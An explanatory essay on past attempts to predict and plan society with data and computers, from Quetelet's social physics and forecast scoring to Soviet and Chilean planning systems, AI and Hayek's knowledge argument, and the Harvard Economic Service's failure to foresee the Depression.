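# Past promises to predict society with data and computers, and what they mean for AI forecasting

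## What does it mean to predict society, and how is a forecast judged?

Social prediction is the attempt to state in advance how large numbers of people will behave, such as how they will vote, what they will buy, how many will commit crimes, or whether their government will fall. Since the early nineteenth century, scientists, officials and journalists have repeatedly argued that a new supply of data or a new kind of machine would make such predictions dependable. Computers greatly strengthened this belief. *Artificially intelligent agents in the social and behavioral sciences* (Holme and Tsvetkova, 2025) recounts that social scientists began simulating people on programmable computers almost as soon as the first ones reached academic researchers in the early 1950s. Some of these social scientists wanted to make forecasts.

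### Three versions of the promise

Adolphe Quetelet (1796–1874), a Belgian astronomer, called his version social physics. According to *Adolphe Quetelet, Social Physics and the Average Men of Science* (2016), he hoped for a science with which researchers could count, measure and predict human actions. He took his method from astronomy. Repeated measurements of one star scatter around its true position in a bell-shaped curve, and averaging enough of them cancels the errors. Jahoda (2015) explains in *Quetelet and the emergence of the behavioral sciences* that Quetelet treated individual circumstances as the errors, and the average over a large population as a reflection of the constant causes underneath. In French criminal court records for 1826 to 1831, he found nearly the same crimes in the same numbers every year. He concluded that one could tell beforehand "how many will be forgers, how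 many poisoners", as translated in *Adolphe Quetelet on crime* on the history-of-mathematics site MacTutor.

This forecast covered only the total number of forgers, not who they would be, and it assumed that next year would look like this year. That assumption was less secure than Quetelet supposed. According to the encyclopedia entry *Lexis, Wilhelm*, the economist John Maynard Keynes pointed out in 1921 that Quetelet and others had asserted the stability with little evidence. The German economist Wilhelm Lexis had already tested it in the 1870s. If every person had the same fixed chance of committing a crime each year, the yearly totals would still vary by luck, by an amount that probability theory can calculate. Lexis devised a ratio to compare the variation in real figures with that amount, and according to MacTutor's *Wilhelm Lexis*, he showed that the assumption of one fixed underlying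 chance frequently failed.

The idea returned with the computer. In 1962, as IEEE Spectrum recounts, the CIA journal *Studies in Intelligence* published *Some Far-Out Thoughts on Computers*, a speculative essay by Orrin Clotworthy, one of the agency's analysts. Clotworthy conceded that the coffee crop, bullfight attendance and refrigerator sales might be unrelated to who would be the next president of Guatemala, but he thought that something lies behind each vote and that a number of that kind might track it. He compared individuals to gas molecules, whose erratic movements cancel out in a large enough group, leaving collective behaviour that a formula can describe. The influence had earlier run the other way. *The physical modelling of society* (Ball, 2002) shows that James Clerk Maxwell, who founded the statistical theory of gases, drew confidence from the regularities that Quetelet and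 his followers had found in society. Clotworthy reported "rising optimism among scholars" but said that, although the machines were already good enough, knowledge of causes and effects in human behaviour lagged behind them, probably by years.

In *The End of Theory*, Chris Anderson (2008), the editor of *Wired*, argued that with enough data, "Correlation is enough", and science could stop looking for models. He generalised from Google, which ranked web pages without any account of why one page was better than another. His other examples were advertising, machine translation and the sequencing of genes from seawater. All four worked, but none was a forecast of an election, a recession or a war.

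### Forecast, nowcast, scenario, plan

Clotworthy's essay contains four different ambitions, and people use the word "predict" for all of them.

A forecast is a statement, made before the outcome is known, of how likely an event is or what value a quantity will take. A prediction of the winner in Guatemala is a forecast. A nowcast is an estimate of the current value of something whose official figure is not yet published. Clotworthy wanted nowcasts when he proposed watching the telltale numbers continuously, so that an analyst could gauge a population's mood at any time between elections. His "daily world political weather map", a running index of how stable each government was, was also a nowcast, despite its name.

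A scenario is a run of a model under stated assumptions, which its makers offer as a "what if". Clotworthy imagined a "stand-in brain", a computer copy of a foreign leader built from his past reactions, which analysts could use to see his likely response to a hypothetical event. Clotworthy would not bet against having one by 2000. A plan is a choice of actions meant to bring about a result. Clotworthy also expected a computer that would use new intelligence on an enemy's forces to constantly update an "optimum counterstrategy".

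Forecasts, nowcasts and scenarios need different tests. A forecast can be compared with the outcome once the date has passed. A nowcast has to come closer to the official figure than the last published figure does, since anyone can look that one up. A scenario usually can't be checked, because its assumptions never come about exactly. Professional futurists do not offer scenarios as forecasts, according to *Don't Feel Bad If You Can't Predict the Future*, an opinion column in Communications of the ACM, though they sometimes attach probabilities to scenarios and are then forecasting.

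Planning requires the most knowledge, because a planner must know what would happen if somebody intervened, and a good forecast does not supply that. Suppose that refrigerator sales rise and fall with the government's vote because both follow incomes. A forecaster can use the sales figures to predict the vote, but a government that hands out refrigerators to win the election may gain no votes. Correlation can be enough for a forecast, but Anderson's slogan goes wrong when someone relies on it to intervene. Quetelet ran into the same difficulty. He took comfort from his crime figures because they suggested that better institutions would make better people. But his forecasts rested on a condition he stated himself, that the same effects follow only "as long as the causes are unchanged", and reform changes the causes.

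### Scoring a forecast

A forecast has to be specific to be scored. When the psychologist Philip Tetlock tested 284 experts on 27,450 predictions, he counted only statements as definite as "In five years, unemployment will be under 10%". The experts did no better than random guessing, according to an account in Communications of the ACM.

For forecasts in the form of probabilities the usual measure is the Brier score, which takes its name from the meteorologist Glenn Brier. It is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome:

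Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (p − o)²

Here N is the number of forecasts, p is the probability the forecaster gave, and o is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Squaring penalizes confident mistakes heavily. A 90% forecast for an event that does not happen scores 0.81, while a 60% forecast scores 0.36.

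A score means little on its own, because a forecaster can score well without knowing anything that distinguishes one case from another. If coups happen in 5% of a certain group of countries in a given year, that 5% is the base rate, the general frequency of that kind of event. In 100 cases with five coups, a forecaster who always says 0% is right 95 times. Each of the five misses has a squared error of 1, so the Brier score is 5/100 = 0.05. A forecaster who always says 5% has a squared error of 0.95² in five cases and 0.05² in the other 95, which gives a Brier score of 0.0475.

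An analyst forecasts coups in 100 countries. She gives ten of them a 40% chance each, and four of those ten have coups. She gives the other ninety a 1% chance each, and one of them has a coup.

| Forecaster | Right, if anything over 50% counts as "yes" | Brier score | Skill against the base rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "no" | 95% | 0.0500 | −5% |
| Always 5% | 95% | 0.0475 | 0% |
| The analyst | 95% | 0.0339 | 29% |

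The percentage of right answers is the same for all three, so the useful comparison is in the last column. A baseline is a simple method, such as "same as last year" or "always the base rate", that a forecasting system must beat to be worth having. Skill is the share of the baseline's error that the forecaster removes, calculated as 1 − (forecaster's score ÷ baseline's score). Quetelet's forecast of French crime would be the baseline in a modern test.

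Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and frequencies. If events to which a forecaster gives 70% happen about 70% of the time, she is well calibrated. It is a virtue, though a cheap one, since the person who always says 5% has it perfectly. The Brier score splits into parts that make the point exact. With b for the base rate,

Brier score = calibration error + b(1 − b) − resolution

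The middle term, 0.0475 in the example, depends only on how common the event is, so no forecaster can change it. Resolution measures how far a forecaster has separated the cases where the event is frequent from those where it is rare. It is zero for the two constant forecasters and 0.0136 for the analyst. The formula also shows why Brier scores should not be compared across different sets of questions. A score of 0.05 can be worthless if the events are rare, while 0.15 is very good for events that happen half the time, because always forecasting the base rate would score 0.25.

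A low base rate also makes alarms less reliable. Suppose a system catches 90% of coups and raises a false alarm in 10% of quiet cases. With a base rate of 5%, a thousand cases contain 50 coups. The system flags 45 of them and 95 quiet cases, so about one alarm in three is real. With a base rate of 1%, the same system, with the same error rates, flags 9 coups and 99 quiet cases, so only 8% of its alarms are real.

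All of this assumes that the forecasts came before the outcomes. Fitting past data is much easier, but it risks overfitting, which means matching chance patterns that do not recur in new data. In the Guatemala example, if there are ten past elections with two candidates each, a data series with no connection to politics, reduced to a yes or a no for each election year, has one chance in 1,024 of matching all ten results. An analyst who collects 10,000 series like this, on subjects such as coffee crops and bullfights, should expect about ten of them to match every result, but each of those ten has only an even chance of predicting the eleventh election correctly.

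This is the flaw in relying on patterns in the data alone. *The End of Theory* (2008), a reply to Anderson posted within days on the blog Earning My Turns, objected that without constraints in the statistical models, the patterns "would be mere coincidences". Adding more series makes the problem worse, while adding more elections fixes it. With twenty elections instead of ten, a useless series has about one chance in a million of a perfect record, and 10,000 such series would probably yield none. An advertising company gets new trials every second, but a country that votes every four years needs four decades to hold ten more elections.

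The standard protection is to test a method on data that were not used to build it. Often the only such data are old, so researchers run a backtest, in which the method forecasts past events as if their outcomes were unknown. Backtests are useful but easy to spoil, because the people who design the method usually know how the past turned out. They also cannot guard against a structural break, a change in how the world works that makes past relationships stop holding. According to Communications of the ACM, models that pass their tests still deteriorate over time, so users have to keep testing them.

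### Where computation delivered: the weather

Weather forecasters publish their scores, so anyone can check their progress. Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, measured skill against a baseline of the normal climate, comparing the forecast departure from it with the actual departure. For forecasts three to ten days ahead, skill had been rising by about one day per decade, so a six-day forecast in 2015 was as accurate as a five-day forecast in 2005. The Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?* gives the same pace for Britain, where a four-day forecast now matches a one-day forecast of thirty years ago. Our World in Data's *Weather forecasts have become much more accurate* reports that the average error in forecasting a hurricane's position 72 hours ahead has fallen from over 400 nautical miles in the 1960s and 1970s to under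 80 today.

Around 1900, the meteorologists Cleveland Abbe and Vilhelm Bjerknes proposed using the equations of physics to calculate future weather from present weather, though nobody could do the calculations at the time. A team at Princeton ran the first computer calculations in 1950, on weather that had already happened, and forecasters in Stockholm produced the first real-time forecasts in 1954. The basic equations have not changed in fifty years, according to The Irish Times' *Talking about the weather*, while computing power grew about a millionfold in thirty years. That growth, together with better satellites and methods, extended the range of forecasts by roughly three days.

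Weather forecasters also measure the state of the atmosphere from which the calculation starts, and a gap in the measurements can cause errors far away. Bauer and colleagues traced much of the error in a bad six-day forecast for Europe in February 2014 to a patch of the tropical East Pacific with few wind observations. When they reran the forecast and held that patch close to its true state, the error over Europe fell by about half. Poor countries have far fewer instruments, and Our World in Data reports that in some of them a one-day forecast can be less accurate than a rich country's seven-day forecast. Since no measurement is perfect and small differences grow, forecasters run the model many times from slightly different starting points and estimate probabilities from the spread of the results. They then compare their forecasts with what happened, every day and all over the world, which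 gives them far more corrections than most people who forecast societies get.

Even so, Bauer and colleagues put the limit of accurate prediction at one to two weeks ahead for high-impact weather and about a month ahead for large-scale patterns.

Since 2023, AI models that learn from past weather instead of solving the equations of motion have joined the physics-based ones. Our World in Data reports that Pangu-Weather, which learned from 39 years of records, matched or beat the leading agencies' forecasts at up to 10,000 times the speed. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts now runs a system that works in real time directly from observations (ECMWF, *From observations to forecasts*, 2026), and Snell's *AIFS-SUBS* (2026) announced experimental forecasts up to six weeks ahead. This is the best support Anderson's essay has had, but it comes from forecasting the atmosphere,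 whose physical laws do not change over time.

A storm warning does not change the storm's course, but people who hear a forecast about society may act on it and so change the outcome. A forecast that does this is called self-affecting. Clotworthy described a version of this problem in 1962. Suppose, he wrote, that American analysts discovered that Tito's popularity in Yugoslavia fell whenever the country drank more slivovitz. They would have to collect the drinking figures in secret, because if Tito learned why they wanted them, he could have the figures falsified.

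## Could computers plan an economy?

Clotworthy's analysts could at least try to collect their figures in secret, but a government that plans its economy can't, because the factories that report the figures also receive the orders. Economists argued for decades about whether such planning could work before anyone had a computer to try it on, and people who write about AI and planning still use their arguments.

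### The calculation debate

The Austrian economist Ludwig von Mises began what economists call the socialist calculation debate. His *Economic Calculation in the Socialist Commonwealth* (1920) describes a state that owns every factory, machine and mine. People would still swap consumer goods, so those goods would have prices. If people exchange one cigar for five cigarettes, he wrote, the administration cannot sensibly treat a cigar as worth three cigarettes. But nobody would buy or sell a lathe or a blast furnace, so nobody could say what one was worth in money. A manager choosing between a way of making boots that used more leather and one that used more labour could not find out which cost the country less.

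The Polish socialist economist Oskar Lange replied in the 1930s. Other economists had already shown that the equilibrium prices in a socialist economy, at which supply matches demand for everything, are the solution to a large set of simultaneous equations. Critics objected that nobody could solve thousands of equations at once. Lange answered that a planning board could find the prices by trial and error. It could start with any prices, raise the price of whatever ran short, lower the price of whatever piled up, and continue until the shortages and surpluses disappeared. Managers of state firms would take the board's prices as given and look for the cheapest way to produce.

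Thirty years later, in *The Computer and the Market* (1967), Lange thought the task had become much simpler. He would now answer his critics, "so what's the trouble?", since an electronic computer could solve the equations in less than a second. He described the market as a slow, pre-electronic computing device whose adjustments might never settle. He did not want to abolish it, though. He accepted that some economic processes were too complex for any computer, and he thought that computed forecasts for consumer goods "have later to be confirmed by the actual working of the market". He gave the computer its largest role in long-term investment, arguing that today's prices reflect today's conditions, which a big investment changes.

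Meanwhile, Friedrich Hayek, one of the critics, had moved the argument away from equations. In *The Use of Knowledge in Society* (1945), he granted that if a planner had all the relevant information, the rest would be a matter of logic, but he argued that nobody has it. One person knows that a machine stands idle in the afternoons, and another knows that a ship will sail half empty. Much of this knowledge loses its value within days. To send it to a planning office as statistics, officials have to lump together things that differ in place and quality, and the decision may depend on those differences.

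In Hayek's account, prices let people use such knowledge without collecting it. Suppose a tin mine closes somewhere, or somebody finds a new use for tin. The price rises, and tens of thousands of users economise in response, though hardly any of them know why it rose. Hayek also objected to reading laws into averages, a habit Quetelet had made popular. He wrote that the totals in economic statistics are fairly stable because people adjust every day, "by B stepping in at once when A fails to deliver". Chance errors, he argued, do not cancel out on a large enough scale to explain the stability. If he was right, the totals may stop being stable once a planner who relies on them takes those daily decisions away from people.

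### What a shadow price is

Neither side of the debate had a practical method for finding the best plan. The Soviet mathematician Leonid Kantorovich developed one in 1939, after a plywood trust asked for help dividing work among its machines. The method, linear programming, finds the most valuable combination of outputs that a limited supply of inputs allows, if all the relationships are proportional, so that, for example, twice the output takes twice the inputs.

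Suppose a ministry has 100 tonnes of steel and 70 weeks of work by skilled crews, and must divide them between two factories.

| | Steel per lot (tonnes) | Crew-weeks per lot | Value per lot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factory A, stoves | 2 | 1 | 5 |
| Factory B, bicycles | 1 | 1 | 3 |

The ministry must choose s lots of stoves and b lots of bicycles to make 5s + 3b as large as possible while keeping 2s + b at or below 100 and s + b at or below 70. If it makes only stoves, the steel runs out after 50 lots, worth 250, and 20 crew-weeks go unused. If it makes only bicycles, crew time runs out after 70 lots, worth 210. The best plan uses up both inputs by making 30 lots of stoves and 40 of bicycles, worth 150 + 120 = 270.

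If the ministry gets one more tonne of steel, it can use it only by moving one crew-week from bicycles to stoves, because every crew is already busy. It then makes one less lot of bicycles, worth 3, and one more lot of stoves, worth 5. The new plan, with 31 lots of stoves and 39 of bicycles, has a value of 272, which is 2 more than before. This gain of 2 is the shadow price of steel. A shadow price is the amount by which the best plan would improve with one more unit of a scarce input. By the same reasoning, an extra crew-week is worth 1.

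Shadow prices are useful to people who can't see the whole plan. Suppose a third factory offers to make bed frames, with each lot needing one tonne of steel and two crew-weeks and having a value of 3.5. At shadow prices the inputs are worth 2 + 2 = 4, so making the frames isn't worthwhile, and the manager can work this out without knowing anything about stoves or bicycles. Hayek gave this role to market prices. Shadow prices also partly answer Mises, because they give the steel a value although nobody has sold any. According to *Programming the USSR*, Kantorovich imagined using the method for the whole national economy as well as for single plants. That would require someone to fill in the table for every product in the country.

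### OGAS, the network that the ministries stopped

Viktor Glushkov, who directed the Institute of Cybernetics in Kyiv, wanted computers to collect the figures for that table. From 1962 he worked on a national computer network called OGAS, its Russian acronym. A centre in Moscow would connect over telephone lines to a hundred or more regional centres, which would connect to about 20,000 local ones in factories and offices. Planners would see current production figures instead of reports that had passed through several layers of officials. Glushkov also hoped that electronic accounting would eventually replace cash. He estimated the cost at no less than 20 billion roubles over fifteen years.

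The network would have let whoever ran it see into every ministry's affairs. The Central Statistical Administration, which collected the country's economic figures, and the Ministry of Finance were rivals, and neither wanted the other to have that access. When the Politburo, the party's highest committee, discussed the plan on 1 October 1970, the finance minister, Vasily Garbuzov, spoke against it. The Politburo settled for a much reduced version. Ministries kept building their own computer systems, most of which could not exchange data with each other, and Glushkov was still pressing for the full network when he died in 1982. The historian Benjamin Peters, in *How Not to Network a Nation* (2016), blames the failure on this kind of competition among institutions that were supposed to cooperate.

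OGAS therefore never tested whether a computer could plan an economy. Its history is better evidence on why the people who hold the figures would share them, a question Lange did not address when he promised a solution in less than a second.

### Cybersyn: what ran and what did not

Chile got further with much less equipment. Salvador Allende, elected president in 1970, had nationalised many industries and needed a way to manage them. In 1971 his government brought in Stafford Beer, a British management consultant who worked in cybernetics, the study of systems that regulate themselves through feedback, as a thermostat does. The resulting system, Project Cybersyn, had four main parts, which reached very different stages of development.

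The telex network went into operation, and factories used it to send their production figures to Santiago. Beer needed the data to arrive at once, and Chile had few computers, but according to the magazine FARSIGHT (2021) it had plenty of telex machines, which send typed messages over wires.

Cyberstride, the statistical program, was partly put into operation. It took regular figures from a factory, such as output, stocks of materials or the number of absent workers, and compared each new figure with that factory's past figures. If a figure fell outside the usual range, the program flagged it and estimated whether it was a one-off, a jump to a new level or the start of a trend, which amounts to a short-term forecast. The warning went to the factory first, and to a higher office only if the factory failed to fix the problem within an agreed time. Only some of the nationalised firms ever supplied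 figures, and these often arrived too late to be useful.

CHECO, a simulator of the Chilean economy, remained an experiment. Programmers in London and Santiago built it to explore scenarios, using system dynamics, the technique of stocks, flows and feedback loops also used for *The Limits to Growth*. The team had too little data to trust its results, and the government did not base policy on it.

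People mostly remember the operations room, because of its photographs. It had screens on every side and seven futuristic chairs, an odd number so that votes could not tie. Beer's team finished a prototype around the end of 1972, but the government never managed the economy from it, and FARSIGHT notes that people changed the displays by hand. Beer also wanted a dial in every home so that families could show how content they were and the government could see the total in real time. This nowcast of public mood, much like the one Clotworthy had imagined, never got beyond a plan.

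Cybersyn's one real trial came in October 1972, when truck owners went on strike against the government and shopkeepers and professionals joined them. Officials used the telex network day and night to find out which factories were short of materials, where working trucks were, and which roads were open, then sent the trucks where they were most needed. The network helped the government keep goods moving, though the strike ended only in November, after Allende brought military officers into his cabinet. The coup of September 1973 ended both the government and the project.

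During the strike, the network carried messages between people who knew about local shortages and people who could help. Fernández Salguero (2026), in *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning*, draws on the work of the historian Eden Medina and values Cybersyn for similar reasons, as a feedback system with distributed data collection and human decisions. Nobody computed an optimal plan, so Cybersyn gives little support to the case for central planning by computer.

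### Can a computer find the plan?

The time needed to solve a linear program grows faster than its size. *In Soviet Union, Optimization Problem Solves You* (Shalizi, 2012) applies this to a national plan. With the fastest methods Shalizi knew of, the guaranteed number of steps grows roughly as n^3.5, where n is the number of quantities to decide, so a problem a thousand times larger takes about 30 billion times as long. The economist Alec Nove put the number of distinct products in the Soviet Union in 1983 at 12 million, counting each type of ball bearing separately. In 2012 a desktop computer could solve a problem of that size in minutes. But a winter coat in Smolensk is no use to someone in Moscow, so the plan needs a separate quantity for each product in each place. Even if the 12-million-product problem took only one second, a plan covering a thousand places would take about a thousand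 years to compute.

In a 1990 foreword to Mises's essay, Yuri Maltsev, who had worked at the Soviet Academy of Sciences, recalled the Soviet economist Nikolai Fedorenko joking that a fully detailed and balanced plan for the next year would take 30,000 years to prepare, even with computers.

Paul Cockshott, a computer scientist, and Allin Cottrell, an economist, have long maintained that the sums are manageable. Cockshott and Cottrell (1997), in *Information and Economics*, repeat the claim while answering Hayek. The method behind it starts from a fixed list of final goods and works out everything needed to make them. The formula comes from the economist Wassily Leontief:

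x = Ax + d

Here d is the list of final goods, A shows how much of each product goes into making one unit of every other, and x is the total output required. The equation is circular, because making steel takes coal and mining coal takes steel. A computer solves it by guessing x, calculating the shortfall, correcting the guess and repeating. Most products need only a few others as inputs, so most of A is zeros, which the program can skip. With ten million products, a hundred inputs each and twenty rounds, this takes about 20 billion multiplications, which an ordinary laptop can do in under a minute.

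Shalizi (2012), in *The Impossible Takes a Little Longer*, accepted the arithmetic but denied that it was planning. In the two-factory example, Cockshott's method starts from 30 lots of stoves and 40 of bicycles and calculates that they take 100 tonnes and 70 crew-weeks, but a planner has to work out how many lots of each to make. The method also assumes that there is only one way to make each product, when much of planning is choosing between a way that uses more steel and a way that uses more labour. Shalizi is right, because a plan can add up and still waste half the steel. Checking that a plan adds up is still useful, and Soviet planners struggled to do even that by hand.

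More computing power weakens this objection. The largest supercomputers are now millions of times faster than a desktop machine of 2012, although Shalizi warned that a national plan would be hard to divide among many processors because everything in it competes for the same labour. He himself described the difficulty as one of scale, not principle. Fixed costs are a harder problem. A flight from Moscow to Novosibirsk costs nearly as much with ten passengers as with a hundred, which breaks the rule of proportionality, and no general method is sure to solve problems of this kind quickly. Shalizi points out that markets also handle fixed costs badly and tend to produce monopolies where those costs are large.

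### What if the factories lie?

Suppose the manager of the stove factory reports that each lot needs 2.5 tonnes of steel instead of 2. The computer then calculates a plan of 20 lots of stoves and 50 of bicycles. The stove factory gets 50 tonnes, uses 40 and keeps 10 in a shed for a bad month. The country gets output worth 250 instead of 270. Nothing in the calculation looks wrong, because this is the best plan given the false figure. A computer could compare the steelworks' deliveries with the factory's receipts, but these would match, since the factory did receive 50 tonnes, so somebody would have to inspect the shed to find the hidden steel.

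Soviet managers had reasons to do this. A hidden reserve let them meet the target when deliveries failed, and if they reported spare capacity, they could expect a higher target the next year. Maltsev describes a rule that set a firm's planned profit as a percentage of its costs, so that it earned more by spending more. Honest mistakes also made the data less reliable. *Optimizing things in the USSR* (Said, 2016) cites a researcher in a 1973 book on Soviet planning who complained that he spent 90% of his time cleaning data and 10% on modelling.

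Shalizi argues that random errors are tolerable because some methods do well on average if the errors don't lean one way, but he saw no good mathematical remedy for deliberate lies. Economists do design rules that make honesty more profitable than lying, and Fernández Salguero tested a simple one, a penalty for exaggerated reports, in a simulated economy. Lying lost money on average. But the result depends on the penalties and on the one kind of exaggeration simulated, and it does not cover managers who lie together. Cockshott and Cottrell state that they will have little to say about incentives. That leaves a large gap in their defence of planning, because rivalry over information stopped OGAS.

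### Knowledge that nobody writes down

Cockshott and Cottrell have a stronger reply to Hayek's argument about local knowledge. Much of the knowledge that he thought only the person on the spot could have is now in databases. He gave the example of a shipper who makes a living by using the spare space on half-empty ships. They answer with SABRE, American Airlines' booking system, which by the 1970s was recording the free seats on each flight. Firms keep their inputs and outputs in spreadsheets, which they could send to a planner. Some knowledge, such as which worker is best at which job, can stay in the factory. The manager there draws up a detailed schedule to meet a target set from above, as happens in any large company.

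They also find a gap in Hayek's tin example. A user who sees the price rise has to decide whether to redesign a product, and the right choice depends heavily on whether the miners are on strike for a month or the mines are running out. The user can't tell which from the price, so the user needs a forecast, and making one requires far more knowledge than Hayek supposed. This is a good point, though a planner would have the same problem.

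SABRE shows that computers can centralise facts once somebody has recorded them. But some knowledge has never been recorded, because the person who has it can't put it into words or hasn't yet noticed that it matters. Economists call this tacit knowledge. Cockshott and Cottrell come close to this idea in a footnote on Christmas shopping, where they observe that many people don't know what they want to buy until they see it in the shop. They take this to mean that wants don't exist beforehand as data that a market or a plan could use. Like Lange, they would let planners learn from what sells. Both proposals keep a market for consumer goods, because neither has another way to get the information.

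### Who decides what the plan is for?

In the table for the two factories, somebody chose to value each lot of stoves at 5 and each lot of bicycles at 3. If they had valued bicycles at 2 instead, the best plan would be to make 50 lots of stoves and no bicycles, even with the same steel, crews and arithmetic.

A private firm can choose between products by comparing the money it would make from each. A planning board that sets prices itself would be judging its plan by prices it had chosen. Kantorovich avoided this problem by having planners fix the proportions in advance, such as three nappies for every towel, and maximise the number of such sets, but someone still has to choose the proportions. Shalizi considered whether citizens could vote on what to produce. They could not vote on 12 million products, so they would vote on summaries, and the officials who filled in the details would make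 most of the choices about who gets what. A dictator would have to delegate in the same way. Shalizi does not think markets are neutral either, because they weight people's wants by how much money they have, so a rich person can outbid a poor person who needs something more.

Cockshott and Cottrell would settle large questions, such as health spending, democratically, and small ones by watching what people buy. This division is reasonable, and it is roughly how parliaments and shops already work, but neither it nor faster computers would help an official rank two factories' claims on the same steel. *Open Loop In Natura Economic Planning* (2020), which is sympathetic to planning in physical quantities, says that even opponents of planning now accept that computation should not be an issue, but that the objection that a planner would not know what to compute is "still very valid".

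### Does AI change Hayek's argument?

Large language models revived the question because they take in text, speech and images as well as statistics. Acemoglu (2023), an economist at MIT, wrote that even if Hayek was right to favour decentralisation, AI may have changed the situation. In the Khaleej Times version of his article, *Would AI-enabled communism work*, he notes that Hayek's view implies even an all-powerful language model could not deal with knowledge that can't enter into statistics. He thought a deeper challenge was that if a few companies own the models through which people get their information, a market economy may no longer use dispersed knowledge in the way Hayek described.

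The most developed case for a change comes from Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025), in *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*. They model a company headquarters and its local managers, for instance a chain of cafés, and ask who should own the ovens. Two numbers matter. The first, λ, measures how much more a manager's effort is worth when headquarters coordinates the sites. The second, α, is the share of the value of a manager's work that she could get without headquarters, from 0 to 1. If local knowledge stays in the manager's head, she should own the ovens, because otherwise she has less reason to learn what the neighbourhood likes. This is Hayek's conclusion in mathematical form. If AI can record her knowledge and pass it on, central ownership is better whenever

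λ > 1 + 3α

This is for two managers. If α is 0.5, coordination has to make effort more than 2.5 times as valuable. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig then limit how much headquarters can take in. With N sites, of which headquarters can process K, the condition becomes

λ > (N/K) × (1 + α(N + 1)/(N − 1))

For 100 cafés and an α of 0.2, the threshold is about 4.8 if headquarters can follow 25 of them, and about 1.2 if AI lets it follow them all. AI moves knowledge to the centre and also lets the centre use more of that knowledge, so the two effects reinforce each other.

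They look mainly to retailing for evidence. In the 1980s the biscuit chain Mrs. Fields had a computer system that told each shop when to mix dough and when to hand out free samples. From 1987 Walmart linked its stores to headquarters by satellite, and central staff decided what each shop would stock. The four largest firms' share of American retail sales rose from under 15% in the 1970s to over 40%. Computers helped move decisions to the head office. But these firms buy their supplies at market prices, know their goal is profit, and lose customers if they plan badly. A state that planned everything would lack all three. The evidence fits Shalizi's remark that planning works within limited domains, which will grow as computers improve, but it gives little reason to expect that planning could extend from Walmart to a whole country.

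Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also list limits, including rare situations with few data, decisions that can't wait for a distant centre, and laws that require a human to decide. They expect these to matter less as AI improves. The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts both the direction and the size of the effect. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, he points out that much of a franchise's unwritten skill, in marketing or supply chains, sits at headquarters, while the local routines are already in a manual. AI could then pass the head office's skills to the café owner, who might no longer need the chain. He also has "quibbles" with drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm. By the same logic, he writes, AI might lead to an age of small entrepreneurs. The model allows both outcomes, depending on whose knowledge AI copies, and nobody has measured that across an economy.

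Direct comparisons between a planner and a market exist only in simulation. In the 2026 benchmark by Fernández Salguero, a computer generates artificial economies with 150 sectors and 140 firms, and scores the planner and the markets on eleven kinds of failure, from unmet basic needs to pollution. Lower scores are better. The planner averaged 0.10, the simulated market 0.31, and a market with extra trading and insurance 0.27. The planner scored best in every economy, including five that a search program had designed to make it lose.

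Fernández Salguero warns against taking this as evidence for planning and explains why. In a typical world, about 41% of sectors had no firm assigned to them, so the market could hardly supply their goods. The planner's score for violations of people's rights was zero by construction. The planner saw consumers' demand only with errors, which is a fair handicap, but it had the full table of inputs needed to make each product, which the firms did not use. The simulation thus gave the planner, from the start, much of the information that Hayek said no planner could have.

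## Why did large economic models struggle to beat simple ones?

An economic forecaster needs to know only where a few totals such as output, prices and unemployment are heading, whereas a planner needs to know what each factory can make. American firms began buying such forecasts in the early twentieth century, and by 1920 some of the sellers worked at universities.

### The Harvard barometer

In 1917 Harvard University set up a committee to make business statistics more useful, and two years later the committee began selling forecasts for $100 a year. *Celebrated, Criticized, and Copied Around the World* (Sambor, 2016) calls the resulting Harvard Economic Service the first forecasting institution to be both a business and a research body. The statistician Warren Persons designed its three-curve chart. Curve A, "speculation", combined industrial share prices with payments through New York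 banks. Curve B, "business", combined payments through banks elsewhere with commodity prices. Curve C, "money", followed interest rates on short-term business loans. Persons removed the seasonal pattern from every series and measured how far each figure was above or below its long-run trend. When curve A fell, the service expected curve B to start falling six to twelve months later.

The chart became famous abroad, and the service's director arranged to collaborate with John Maynard Keynes and other European economists, according to Friedman (2009), *The Harvard Economic Service and the Problems of Forecasting*. From 1904 to 1913 the three curves followed one another closely. But Fair, Shapiro and Dominguez (1986), in *Forecasting the Depression*, point out that the Harvard economists had searched data from those same years for series that fit, which risks overfitting. Persons left the war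 years off the chart because the normal relations between the curves had broken down.

The chart did well at first on new data. Curve A fell steeply from late 1919, and curve B followed after July 1920, as the country entered a sharp slump. In February 1921 the service forecast a moderate revival that spring, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Business Revival of Small Proportions Predicted*. Industrial production stopped falling in the spring, and by December it was about 10% above its low.

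In April 1929 the service warned in its weekly letter of "some recession", and in May it reported more signs of one. Share prices then climbed all summer, and the service became less worried. On 2 November, days after the stock market crash, it wrote that the recession was "not the precursor of business depression". In late December it forecast a recovery for the spring, and in June 1931 it announced that improvement had begun. Production kept falling until the summer of 1932. Irving Fisher, the Yale economist who ran a rival service, was even more optimistic. In May 1930 he likened the recession to a thunder-shower and the slump of 1920–21 to a tornado.

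The economist James Tobin retold a story about that summer from W. L. Crum, a Harvard professor. A statistical assistant at the service noticed that the charts pointed to a sharp downturn. Crum saw no reason to expect one and feared that a gloomy forecast from such an influential source could itself damage the markets, so he kept it out of the published report.

To find out whether the assistant was right, Fair and colleagues fitted modern equations to the data of the time. Their simplest equation forecast industrial production, P, from its own last two monthly values:

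log Pₜ = 0.037 + 1.399 log Pₜ₋₁ − 0.413 log Pₜ₋₂

An autoregression is an equation that forecasts a series from its own past. The two coefficients here add up to almost 1, so the forecasts stay close to the latest figure. A larger set of equations also included the three Harvard curves. The table shows the change in production that each method forecast for the next two years.

| Data up to | Past production only | With the Harvard curves | What happened |
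|---|---|---|---|
| June 1929 | −5% | −15% | −30% |
| September 1929 | −6% | +18% | −37% |

The assistant had a point in June, but by September share prices had risen so much that the same curves pointed to a boom. Even the June warning came from a spring dip in curve A that other share indexes do not show. Fair and colleagues conclude that nobody could have forecast the Depression from 1920s data, which included only one sharp slump.

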